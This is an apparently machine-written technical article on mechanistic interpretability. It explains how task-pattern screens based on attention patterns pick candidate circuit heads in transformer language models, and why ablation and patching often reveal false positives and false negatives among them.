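# Task-pattern screens for finding circuits in language models, and their false positives

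## Attention heads, circuits and the search for candidates

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal computations. Researchers studying language models often try to find the components that carry out a particular task, such as repeating a phrase or choosing the right name to end a sentence. A component here means any part of the model that can be measured and removed separately. Even a small model has over a hundred attention heads and tens of thousands of neurons, so researchers often shorten the list before they test anything. They work out what a component involved in the task would have to do, measure every component's activity on suitable prompts, and keep the ones whose activity fits. This filter is called a task-pattern screen, and the components that pass it form a candidate circuit. Testing shows that some of these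 components contribute nothing to the model's answer.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

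Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that works on every position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as reading from the vector it receives and adding its result back. The running total at each position, called the residual stream, is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. Early layers affect later ones only through this stream. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can delete or replace one of them and let the rest of the model run.

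Attention heads move information from one position to another. Each attention block contains several, working in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues split a head into two parts. One part determines where the head reads. It compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and a head "attends to" a token when that token gets a large weight. The other part determines what the head copies from the places it reads and how it writes the result back. The output at position i is

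hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, and W is a fixed matrix that the model learned in training. The weights A and the matrix W come from different sets of parameters. Two heads can therefore have identical attention patterns and opposite effects, one raising the score of the word it reads and the other lowering it.

### Two running tasks

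Induction is the completion of a repeated sequence. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the correct next token is B. For example, "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" should continue with "sat". Tests usually use random tokens so that memorised phrases don't help. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) used 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with one random pair A B and a second A later.

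*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties on repeated random tokens. When a token A recurs, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier A, and its output raises that token's logit. Attention patterns are evidence only about the first property. An induction head also depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token one position forward. The induction head uses this information to find the position after the earlier A.

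The other task is indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to", the model should predict "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, does this. One way to solve the task is to list the names, strike out the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found heads for each step. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and write a signal that makes later heads attend less to that name. Name-mover heads, also at the final "to", then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. A composed task is one that, like this, needs several kinds of head in sequence. A screen for name movers would use the final "to"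 as its query position, the place from which it measures attention, and "Mary" as its target position.

Researchers score both tasks in two main ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model's most probable next token is the right one. Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's average probability was only 49 per cent, because the model also assigns probability to tokens that are neither name.

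### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is the part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. It is a subgraph of the model's graph, in which the nodes are heads and MLPs and an edge joins two nodes when one reads the other's output. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by switching off everything outside it. The circuit, which has 26 heads, kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference.

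A task may have more than one circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were, and found circuits with different connections that did the same computation. They define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. Which subgraph they find depends on how they draw the graph, select the edges and measure success.

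Ablation is the basic test of whether a component matters. To zero-ablate a name-mover head, a researcher runs the Mary-and-John prompt, sets the head's output to zero, lets the later layers compute as usual, and measures how far the logit difference falls. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation instead, replacing the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference sentences followed the same templates but contained three unrelated names, so the replacement kept the information that a name belongs there but not which name.

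Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching a component that handles only those shared features has no effect. Ablation could not distinguish such a component from one that carries information about the landmark.

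The direction of the patch matters too. Putting activations from an altered prompt into the normal run tests whether a component is necessary, and putting normal activations into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one repairs the output, but corrupting only one leaves it unchanged.

### Ranking, screen, test

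Xu searches for a circuit in three stages. The first ranks heads by a general importance indicator, a score of how much specialised work they seem to do, without reference to any task. The score reflects how many independent directions a head's output spans across prompts, summed over training. The second stage, the task-pattern screen, computes each head's selectivity (roughly, how much more it attends to the target position than elsewhere) and keeps the heads above a threshold. The third ablates the surviving heads as a group and compares the damage with that from ablating an equal number of random heads in the same layers.

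According to Xu, none of the stages is sound alone. The ranking cannot distinguish an induction head from a previous-token head. Screening without the ranking makes it easy for a researcher to try one pattern after another until something fits. Only the ablation can show that the proposed circuit is wrong.

Researchers screen heads before ablating them mostly because screening takes less compute. One pass over the prompts yields the attention patterns of all heads, and a researcher can apply any number of screens to the same recordings. Ablating heads one at a time takes a run for each head, so the number of runs is the number of layers times the heads per layer, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. That comes to 128 runs over the data for Pythia 1B and 256 for OLMo 1B, two open models of about a billion parameters.

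Those numbers are manageable, since Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 head ablations on 34 models over the course of the models' training. Sets of heads are harder to test. One head can compensate for the loss of another, so a researcher may have to remove several together to see any effect, and there are about 265 million ways to choose five heads out of 128. Testing finer components takes even more computation, because exact patching needs a separate intervention for every component on every prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, work with models that have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer. Attribution patching is a fast alternative to screens that estimates all the effects from gradients in a single backward pass, though Zhang and colleagues stress that its estimates can be far off.

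### Where pattern and effect part

Every task-pattern screen rests on the inference that a head that attends where the task requires also performs the task. The idea is older than circuit research. Kadem and Zheng recount that early studies of transformers found heads that linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to their antecedents, and that researchers came to treat such patterns as explanations. Two papers undermined this practice in 2019. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction, and Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that removing the most attended words often changed little. Those results concern which words matter to a model, while screens are used to infer which heads matter, so the results caution against that inference but don't refute it.

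A screen does not measure everything needed to infer that a head does the task. A head that attends to "Mary" from the final "to" does the task only if it also writes something that favours "Mary" and the model does not already have the answer from elsewhere. The first condition fails for two heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues call negative name movers, which attend to the names as name movers do but push down the logit of the name they read. The second may fail in Pythia 1B. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) ablated the five heads with the strongest name-mover pattern in that model, and top-1 accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. Xu's explanation is that earlier layers have already encoded the answer, and the late heads attend to "Mary" because of it.

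A false positive is a component that passes the screen even though removing it harms task performance no more than removing comparable components does. A false negative is a component that fails the screen even though removing it harms performance more than removing comparable components does.

| | Removing it does more harm than removing comparable components | Removing it does no more harm than that |
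|---|---|---|
| **Passes the screen** | True positive | False positive |
| **Fails the screen** | False negative | True negative |

Heads whose removal improves the result, like the Pythia heads, belong in the right-hand column.

Both errors occur in practice. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer concentrate their attention equally sharply, yet ablating one has a large effect and ablating the other has almost none. Sharp attention is a looser criterion than attention to a particular target, so this is a mild test of the inference. Both errors also occur within a single layer in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Two heads expected to serve particular kinds of sycophancy had almost no effect when ablated.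 A third head did matter, but none of six attention-based measures had identified it.

For induction, a screen for heads that attend to the token after the earlier A gives a false negative because it misses previous-token heads, which attend elsewhere. In Pythia 1B, no head belongs to both groups, yet accuracy on induction fell from 4.05 per cent to zero when Xu ablated the eight previous-token heads together. This does not show that each of the eight is needed.

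A component is a false positive only relative to a stated behaviour. Ablating those eight heads lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy on indirect objects by 82 percentage points. Xu found that it did not reduce performance on another task, completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

The choice of metric matters as much. OLMoE, a model that activates about one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time, has a top-1 accuracy of only 58.6 per cent on indirect objects, although it scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.6 per cent of prompts. When its top answer is wrong, it is usually a word that is not a name. When Xu ablated the model's S-inhibition candidates, top-1 accuracy barely moved, but the logit difference dropped from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads are false positives only if judged by accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda would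 trust the logit difference, because accuracy changes only when an intervention pushes the answer across a threshold and can therefore miss a component that contributes a good deal. But the logit difference also changes when an intervention only lowers the score of the wrong answer, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

Even with the behaviour and the metric fixed, the label is only as reliable as the ablation behind it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) demonstrates that the outcome can depend on the exact point in the computation at which the researcher zeroes a head. It can also depend on how the rest of the model responds. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by just 5 per cent, because backup heads that normally do not move the name took over. Judged by that number alone,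 the name movers would look like false positives, although they write the answer in the intact model.

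## General importance indicators and why they do not isolate a task

To find a circuit, Xu first ranks heads by how much their outputs vary. A head that writes almost the same vector on every prompt adds little more than a constant, while a head whose output changes with the text must be responding to something in it. The ranking helps only if it puts the heads that a given task depends on near the top.

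### From outputs to a score

Xu runs 2,000 prompts through a saved checkpoint of the model and records one head's output at one position in each prompt, such as the second A in an induction prompt. These vectors form the rows of a matrix. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how far the outputs extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Squaring each value and dividing by the sum of the squares gives shares that add up to one. Xu turns the shares into a single number, the participation ratio (PR):

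pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²

PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The exponent is the entropy of the shares, and the exponential converts it into an effective number of directions. A head that always writes along one direction has a PR of 1. Shares of (0.5, 0.5) have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, and a PR of 2. Shares of (0.9, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.325 and a PR of 1.38.

"Participation ratio" usually means one over the sum of the squared shares, which gives 2 and 1.22 for the same two cases. Xu's quantity is instead an entropy-based effective rank, which weights weak directions more heavily. A head with one share of 0.9 and ten shares of 0.01 scores 1.74 by Xu's formula and 1.23 by the usual one.

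The ranking score adds up the excess over 1 across the checkpoints t of a training run:

I = Σₜ max(PRₜ − 1, 0) · Δ log(tokensₜ)

Because the weights are logarithmic, training from 0.5 to 1 billion tokens counts as much as training from 150 to 300 billion.

Xu prefers this integral to a simpler score, the spread, which is a head's highest PR minus its lowest. In the Pythia models, untrained first-layer heads distribute their attention over all positions and start with a PR near 60. Their PR falls to between 2 and 30 by the end of training, which gives them a high spread. Xu also compared the scores on a 124-million-parameter model, but that evidence for the integral is weaker than it looks. The top five heads by integral had a mean selectivity of 5,791, against 155 for the top five by spread, though a single previous-token head with a selectivity of 27,776 accounts for 5,555 of the 5,791.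 Some standard attention pattern fit 97 per cent of the top 30 heads by integral and 93 per cent of the top 30 by spread, a difference of one head.

### One task, six seeds

To test whether PR can point to a circuit, Xu used a model with 51 million parameters and 128 heads, small enough to train six times with different random seeds. The training text was children's stories, with occasional passages that contain a secret code and, later, a request for it. All six models learned to retrieve the code.

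In one of them, the PR of four first-layer heads, measured at the position where the model has to answer, rose from about 2 at step 400 to between 22 and 25 by step 1,000, close to the ceiling of 32 set by the length of the output vector. Accuracy rose from 5 to 92 per cent over the same steps. No other head's PR changed by more than 12. Xu attributes the rise to the heads first reading one default position and then learning to read the codeword wherever it stood, so that their output began to vary with the 512 possible codewords. Their attention fits this account, since they gave the codeword 42 to 95 times as much weight as an average other position, compared with 2 to 18 times for the rest of the layer.

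Ablating the four heads at step 4,000 cut accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15. Ablating four other heads from the same layer had no effect (0.85). Ablating all sixteen first-layer heads lowered accuracy only slightly further, to 0.13, but it also raised the model's loss on general text from 1.71 to 3.96, compared with 1.82 when only the four heads were ablated.

Xu picked these heads without using right answers or running ablations. The selection still depended on the task, because the prompts and the position came from it and Xu compared PR values over the steps in which the model was learning to retrieve the code. Xu also picked the heads by spread, so the result provides little evidence about the integral.

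In the other five models, the same procedure picked different heads, all in the last three layers, and the evidence is less clear. In one of these models, ablating the four picked heads cut accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27, while ablating a random set from the same layers left it at 0.52. But ablating the four first-layer heads that mattered in the original model cut accuracy to 0.25, although they did not stand out by PR here. (The caption to Xu's summary figure says that one seed's heads have no effect in another seed's model, which is inconsistent with this result.) Xu concludes that both models rely on the same four heads. That is doubtful, because the heads in a layer start out interchangeable, so head 3 in one run has no special relation to head 3 in another. Xu reports no ablation of other first-layer heads in this model, so perhaps any four would have done similar damage. Either way, the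 task depended on first-layer heads that the indicator did not pick.

### Where the ranking fails

The 124-million-parameter model is a copy of GPT-2's design with 144 heads, trained on web text. Xu ablated its top six picks and measured induction:

| Condition | Top-1 accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 16.1% | |
| Top six picks ablated | 0.85% | 15.25 |
| Matched-random control | 10.6% | 5.5 |

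Ablating the six picks did 2.8 times as much damage as the control, although Xu puts the figure at about 4. Only three of the six were induction heads, and performance fell by 5 to 10 points when Xu ablated any one of these alone. The other three were previous-token heads, each of which lowered performance by at most 1 point when ablated. They may still matter as a group, since induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but it would be wrong to identify all six as induction heads. The six also can't be the top six by integral, because the previous-token head with very high selectivity ranks fifth by integral and is not among them.

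The list is just as mixed further down. Of the top 30 heads by integral, 14 attend mainly to the current token, 9 to the previous one, and only 5 are induction heads. In Pythia 410M, a later screen for induction found 11 heads, only 3 of which were in the top 30.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, reports that at a billion parameters the induction heads no longer rank at the top. Generic heads in the first two layers and heads that attend mostly to the first token outrank them, even though the prompts are induction prompts and the measurements come from the position where induction takes place.

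The formula helps explain this. A first-layer head that always reads the current token has a high PR because the prompts contain random tokens, so its output differs on almost every prompt. This is true whether or not any later layer uses that output to find B. The PR also ignores the size of the outputs. Shrinking every output of a head to a thousandth of its length would leave the shares, and therefore the PR, unchanged, although the head could then hardly affect the answer. And a head that passes on a single yes-or-no signal can have a PR close to 1 even when the whole task depends on it.

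The logarithmic weights may worsen the problem in Pythia 1B. With the checkpoints Xu used, nearly half of the total weight falls on the first 0.2 per cent of training, when first-layer heads still have the high PR that comes from untrained attention.

A head's PR is weak evidence of its job, because it can be nearly the same before and after the head learns that job. The strongest induction head in Pythia 1B had a PR of 27 after half a billion training tokens, when its selectivity for the induction target was 0.2, less than uniform attention would give. At the end of training its PR was 28 and its selectivity 182. In all ten induction heads that Xu examined across three models, PR was already high by the time selectivity crossed its threshold. But Xu chose those heads because they had ended up as induction heads, so the finding doesn't show that a rise in PR predicts which heads will become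 them.

A high PR also doesn't mean that a head matters yet. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, took groups of heads that have a clear role by the end of training and ablated them at earlier checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, the heads that later became previous-token heads had a PR of 32 after one billion tokens, but removing them did no damage. The heads that later became first-token heads had a PR of 10.5 after half a billion tokens, and removing them made no difference either. At two billion tokens their PR was 12.2, and removing them did cause damage. Each comparison used only five random control sets, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

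### Rankings that include the task

A researcher can also make the ranking task-specific from the start. The simplest way is to ablate each component alone and sort the components by how far the task score falls. In the 124-million-parameter model, this would have separated the three induction heads from the three previous-token heads. The method works badly when components share a function. In the secret-code model, ablating the four first-layer heads one at a time lowered the score by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points, a total of 37, whereas ablating them together lowered it by 69. Ablating the 1-point head alone lowered the score no more than ablating a random set of first-layer heads, so that head would have ranked near the bottom.

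The other drawback is that each component needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts every neuron at every token position as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion components for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces all those runs with an estimate. It needs an original prompt, a reference prompt with a different answer, and a score L such as the logit difference. For a component with output a,

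estimated effect = (a_reference − a_original) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a, computed on the original prompt, measures how much the score changes per small change in each number of the output. If a head's output shifts by (2, −1) between the prompts and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the estimated change in the score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component.

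The pair of prompts ties the ranking to the task. As in activation patching, a head that handles only what the two prompts share gets an estimate close to zero, even if its PR over a varied batch would be high. Two unrelated prompts would not isolate the task in this way, because almost every component's output would differ between them.

### AtP* and its two repairs

The estimate assumes that the score responds linearly, and Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which that assumption makes the estimate miss important components.

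Saturated attention is one case where the gradient estimate fails. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.999, and patching would lower the underlying match score by 10. The weight would drop to about 0.04. But the softmax curve is almost flat at 0.999, with a slope of about 0.001, so the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.01. AtP*, an improved version of the method, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This adds less compute than two forward passes.

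The gradient estimate can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a component may raise the score directly by 1.0 and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 0.01. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect keeps it from cancelling the direct effect.

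Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only as a prefilter. They sort components by estimated effect, then patch them one by one from the top. Patching exposes false positives, so these add only a little computation. A component ranked far down the list may never be tested, so both repairs target false negatives. The researchers also patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper limit on the largest effect they could have missed. On Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer runs than any of the alternatives they tried, and AtP* improved on it.

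### What has replaced it

Most newer methods keep the two prompts and change how they estimate the effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses two of them for large-scale circuit analysis. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In the saturated attention example, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points predicts a drop of 0.96, which is almost exactly right.

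The second method, relevance patching, still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from a backward pass that treats some nonlinear parts of the network as constants. On 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with true patching effects for MLP outputs was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, possibly because the method holds attention weights fixed, so a head's score omits its effect on where later heads read, which is how S-inhibition heads work.

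Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. They add a second-order term for the curvature of that response, and a large term relative to the original estimate warns that the estimate may be unreliable. In GPT-2, attribution patching ranked a duplicate-token head 27th when its true effect ranked 7th; the warning score flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Averaged over the five most important components, the error on indirect objects in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20 to 8 per cent, and to 4 per cent when the correction was applied in five small steps. On factual recall in the same model, it fell only from 53 to 49 per cent. In Pythia 410M, a single large step raised the indirect-object error from 22 to 47 per cent. Zhang and Wang argue that AtP*'s repairs are too local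 to remove the main error, but they left both AtP* and relevance patching out of their main comparison, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is best.

The most recent approach again combines estimates with exact patches. Zhang and colleagues patch a small, representative sample of components, take the median error of their estimates, and shift the estimates for all unpatched components by that amount. They use the remaining runs to check the largest estimates, as Kramár and colleagues do. On Gemma 2 9B this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time for checks alone. The gain hardly matters for drawing up a shortlist, because both procedures found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. A version that learns its corrections from earlier prompts raised the error of the average effects by 52 per cent on indirect objects in Qwen2.5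 7B.

Spectral scores can find task heads too, if they use the model's gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by a spectral analysis of gradients over paraphrased prompts, without comparing them to an altered prompt. Its top ten heads all belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, as do the top ten from EAP-IG.

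## How a task-pattern screen is computed

To compute a task-pattern screen, a researcher decides where in the prompt a useful head would read and what it would read there, then scores every head by how strongly it reads that information from that place.

### Five steps

Xu's screen for induction is a simple case.

1. Choose the query position. In the 256-token induction prompts, this is the second A, where the model has to predict B.
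2. Name the target position, here the B that follows the first A.
3. Average each head's attention weight from the query position to the target position over all the prompts.
4. Divide the average by a baseline, meaning the weight that an ordinary position would get. The quotient is the head's selectivity.
5. Keep the heads whose selectivity is at least 50.

The query position can determine whether the selected heads matter. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares ways of selecting 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. Sets selected by attention from the last token of the prompt failed the ablation test against random heads. The strongest sets were selected using the same kind of query wording, but with attention measured from a different position.

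The query position matters less for patterns that a head can show anywhere in a text. Xu measured the 124-million-parameter model again at five query positions. Of the 14 heads that attend mainly to the current token, 11 kept that label at all five positions, and 7 of the 9 previous-token heads kept theirs.

Averaging also hides how a head's attention varies across prompts. A mean weight of 0.5 can come from a head that puts half of its attention on the target in every prompt, or from one that puts all of its attention there in half the prompts and none in the rest.

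### Six standard patterns

Xu scores every head on six patterns.

| Pattern | Target position |
|---|---|
| Induction | The token after the earlier occurrence of the current token |
| Previous-token | One position back |
| Duplicate-token | The earlier occurrence of the current token |
| First-token | The first position in the text |
| Self | The current position |
| Local | Two to five positions back, averaged |

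There are two ways to use the scores. One is to label each head by its strongest pattern, if its selectivity for that pattern is at least 30. The other is to pick one pattern and keep every head that scores high enough on it, whatever else the head does. For the second, Xu sets the threshold at 50 for induction heads and 100 for previous-token heads, whose selectivities are much higher.

The two methods can disagree about a head. One head in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for the induction target. Labelling classifies it as a first-token head and excludes it from the induction search, yet ablating it alone halves the model's induction accuracy. Such cases are common in larger models, where most heads put much of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Xu therefore screens all heads for induction directly. The previous-token screen still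 requires both the label and a selectivity of 100, so it can miss a head whose second-strongest pattern is attention to the previous token.

### What the ratio divides by

Xu defines selectivity as

selectivity = a / (1 / (T − k))

where a is the average attention to the target, T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. The denominator is the weight that each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly. With 256 tokens and one target it equals 1/255. Since a cannot exceed 1, selectivity cannot exceed 255.

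Xu reports far higher values, such as 681 for the top induction head in the 124-million-parameter model and 98 million for a previous-token head in Pythia 1B. Xu must therefore have divided by the attention that each head actually gives to other positions. Xu's results for the secret-code model support this, because they include a measured baseline for every head, between 0.003 and 0.004. Xu also had to switch to higher numerical precision for early checkpoints of Pythia 1B because the baseline was too small to represent at the lower precision, which could not happen with a constant of 1/255.

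The two baselines give very different results for a sharply focused head. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on B, its selectivity against the uniform baseline is 0.9 × 255, or about 230. If the remaining 0.1 is spread over the other 255 positions, each gets about 0.00039, and the selectivity against the other baseline is 0.9 / 0.00039, or about 2,300. In general, if all attention away from the target counts towards the baseline, this selectivity is 255a / (1 − a), where a is the attention on the target.

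| Attention to target | Selectivity, uniform baseline | Selectivity, measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.164 | 42 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 255 |
| 0.9 | 230 | 2,295 |
| 0.99 | 252 | 25,245 |
| 0.9999974 | 255 | 98 million |

At the top of the scale, selectivity mostly reflects how little of a head's attention falls outside the target. The highest selectivity in the 124-million-parameter model, 27,776, comes from a head with 0.991 of its attention on the target. The Pythia head's selectivity is about 3,500 times as high, but its share of attention on the target is less than one percentage point higher. A head can pass a threshold of 50 with only a sixth of its attention on the target.

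A head can pass with much less attention on the target if the baseline leaves out some of the other positions, as Xu's seems to. One Pythia 1B head has selectivities of 1,433 for the first token, 73 for the previous token and 70 for the current one. If the baseline included every position except the target, those values would require 85, 22 and 22 per cent of the head's attention, which add up to more than 100 per cent. The values are possible only if the baseline for each pattern excludes the other patterns' target positions.

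This matters for heads that attend mostly to the first token. Suppose such a head puts 95 per cent of its attention there, and the baseline ignores that position. The head divides the other 5 per cent between B and 254 ordinary positions. If B gets 0.8 per cent and each ordinary position gets 0.016 per cent, the head's selectivity is 50 and it passes as an induction head. The screen does not measure how large a vector the head copies from B, which determines whether 0.8 per cent of its attention can affect the answer.

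A bounded score avoids the extreme values. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying language models, has a standard detector, documented in *transformer_lens.head_detector module*. By default it computes the share of a head's attention that falls on the expected pairs of positions. If the head in the last example behaved the same way at every position, it would score 0.008. With the detector's option to ignore the first token, the same head would score 0.16, so the choice of what to exclude matters here too.

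### Induction scores on random and ordinary text

Xu's prompts contain one repetition each. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, get more measurements from each sequence by taking 50 random tokens r₁ … r₅₀ and repeating the whole series as r′₁ … r′₅₀. A head's induction score on one sequence is

S = Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to 50

where a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) is the attention from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Yin and Steinhardt average S over 1,000 sequences and divide by the total attention, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

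They also replace the threshold with a rank, treating the top 2 per cent of heads in each model as its induction heads. In Pythia 410M that would be about 8 heads, whereas 11 pass Xu's threshold. Using a rank makes models of different sizes easy to compare, but it selects the same share of heads from every model, even one in which hardly any head shows the pattern.

In random tokens, little besides the repetition would lead a head to attend to B, but models rarely process such text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool that Anthropic built for inspecting attention heads, computes the score on ordinary text instead. It finds every place where a token recurs and averages the head's attention from the later occurrence to the token that followed the earlier one. That token may also be the subject of the sentence or a name the passage repeats, so a head can score well without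 doing induction. The score counts only exact repetitions, so it misses heads that match similar tokens, such as words that rhyme. Luger and colleagues found such heads in the later layers of Claude Haiku 3.5.

### Screens for composed tasks

None of the six patterns describes a head that attends from the end of a sentence to the right name. For composed tasks, Xu writes a new screen for each step the task seems to need. The examples below use the earlier sentence about Mary, John and the bottle, "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", a list such as "Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday Friday", and "Mary lives in Paris. John lives in Rome. Mary lives in".

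| Screen | Query position | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Attention to "Mary" divided by the larger of the weights on the two "John"s |
| Subject-attending (S-inhibition) | Final "to" | Either "John" | The larger "John" weight; it must be at least 0.1 and at least twice the weight on "Mary" |
| Start-year | Final "17" | "41" | Attention to "41" divided by mean attention elsewhere |
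| Self-attention (next item in a list) | "Friday" | "Friday" | Attention to "Friday" divided by mean attention elsewhere |
| Variable binding | Final "in" | "Paris" | Attention to "Paris" divided by mean attention elsewhere |

The name-mover score divides a head's attention to the right name by its attention to the wrong one, so a head that attends strongly to both scores about 1. The score has no minimum weight, so a head that gives "Mary" 0.02 and "John" 0.001 scores 20, as high as the best name-mover candidate in Pythia 1B. The subject-attending screen uses the inverse ratio, so no head can score well on both, and a head that attends to both names to compare them would fail both. This second screen also sets a minimum weight, and it ranks the heads that pass by their attention to "John" rather than by the ratio.

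The variable-binding screen doesn't compare the right answer with the wrong one, so a head that attends to cities can rank high even if it barely distinguishes between them. The five highest-ranking heads in Pythia 1B give the right city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the other city.

Xu's self-attention screen is the least closely matched to the heads it is meant to find. It looks for successor heads, which *Successor Heads* (2023) defines by their output. The paper's test runs a token such as "Monday" through the head's output matrices and checks whether the head raises "Tuesday" more than any other day. A head qualifies if it passes for more than half of the tokens in a set of days, months, numbers and similar series. Xu's screen checks only that the head attends to the current token, which many heads do without raising the next item in a series.

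A candidate can score high even when it gives most of its attention to an item other than the current one. The screen's top candidate in Pythia 1B gives 7 per cent of its attention to the current item and 91 per cent to the previous item. It still scores 9.5 because the baseline leaves out the previous item. The other three items share about 2 per cent, or 0.7 per cent each, and 7 is roughly ten times 0.7. If the baseline included the previous item, the score would be 0.3.

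These prompts are too short for the usual thresholds to be meaningful. A list prompt has five tokens, so even a head that attends only to the target would score just 4 against a uniform baseline. Xu instead takes the five highest-ranking heads from each of these screens. Each screen therefore yields five candidates per model, even if none of the model's heads shows the pattern clearly. For example, OLMo 1B's fifth name-mover candidate attends to "Mary" only 2.25 times as much as to "John".

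### Choosing the threshold

Xu's threshold of 50 for induction comes from Pythia 410M, where Xu ablated progressively larger sets of heads.

| Heads ablated in Pythia 410M | Top-1 accuracy on induction |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7% |
| Top six by the general importance ranking | 2.1% |
| 8 heads with selectivity of at least 100 | 0.10% |
| 11 heads with selectivity of at least 50 | 0.0% |

A search confined to the top 30 heads in the general ranking would have missed eight of the 11, including the one with the highest induction selectivity in the model (203). This is good evidence for screening every head, but weaker evidence that all 11 belong to the circuit. On 2,000 prompts, 3.7 per cent is 74 right answers and 0.10 per cent is 2, so the evidence for the last three heads comes from only two prompts. The comparison also has no matched-random control, so it does not show how much accuracy would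 have fallen after ablating 11 random heads in the same layers.

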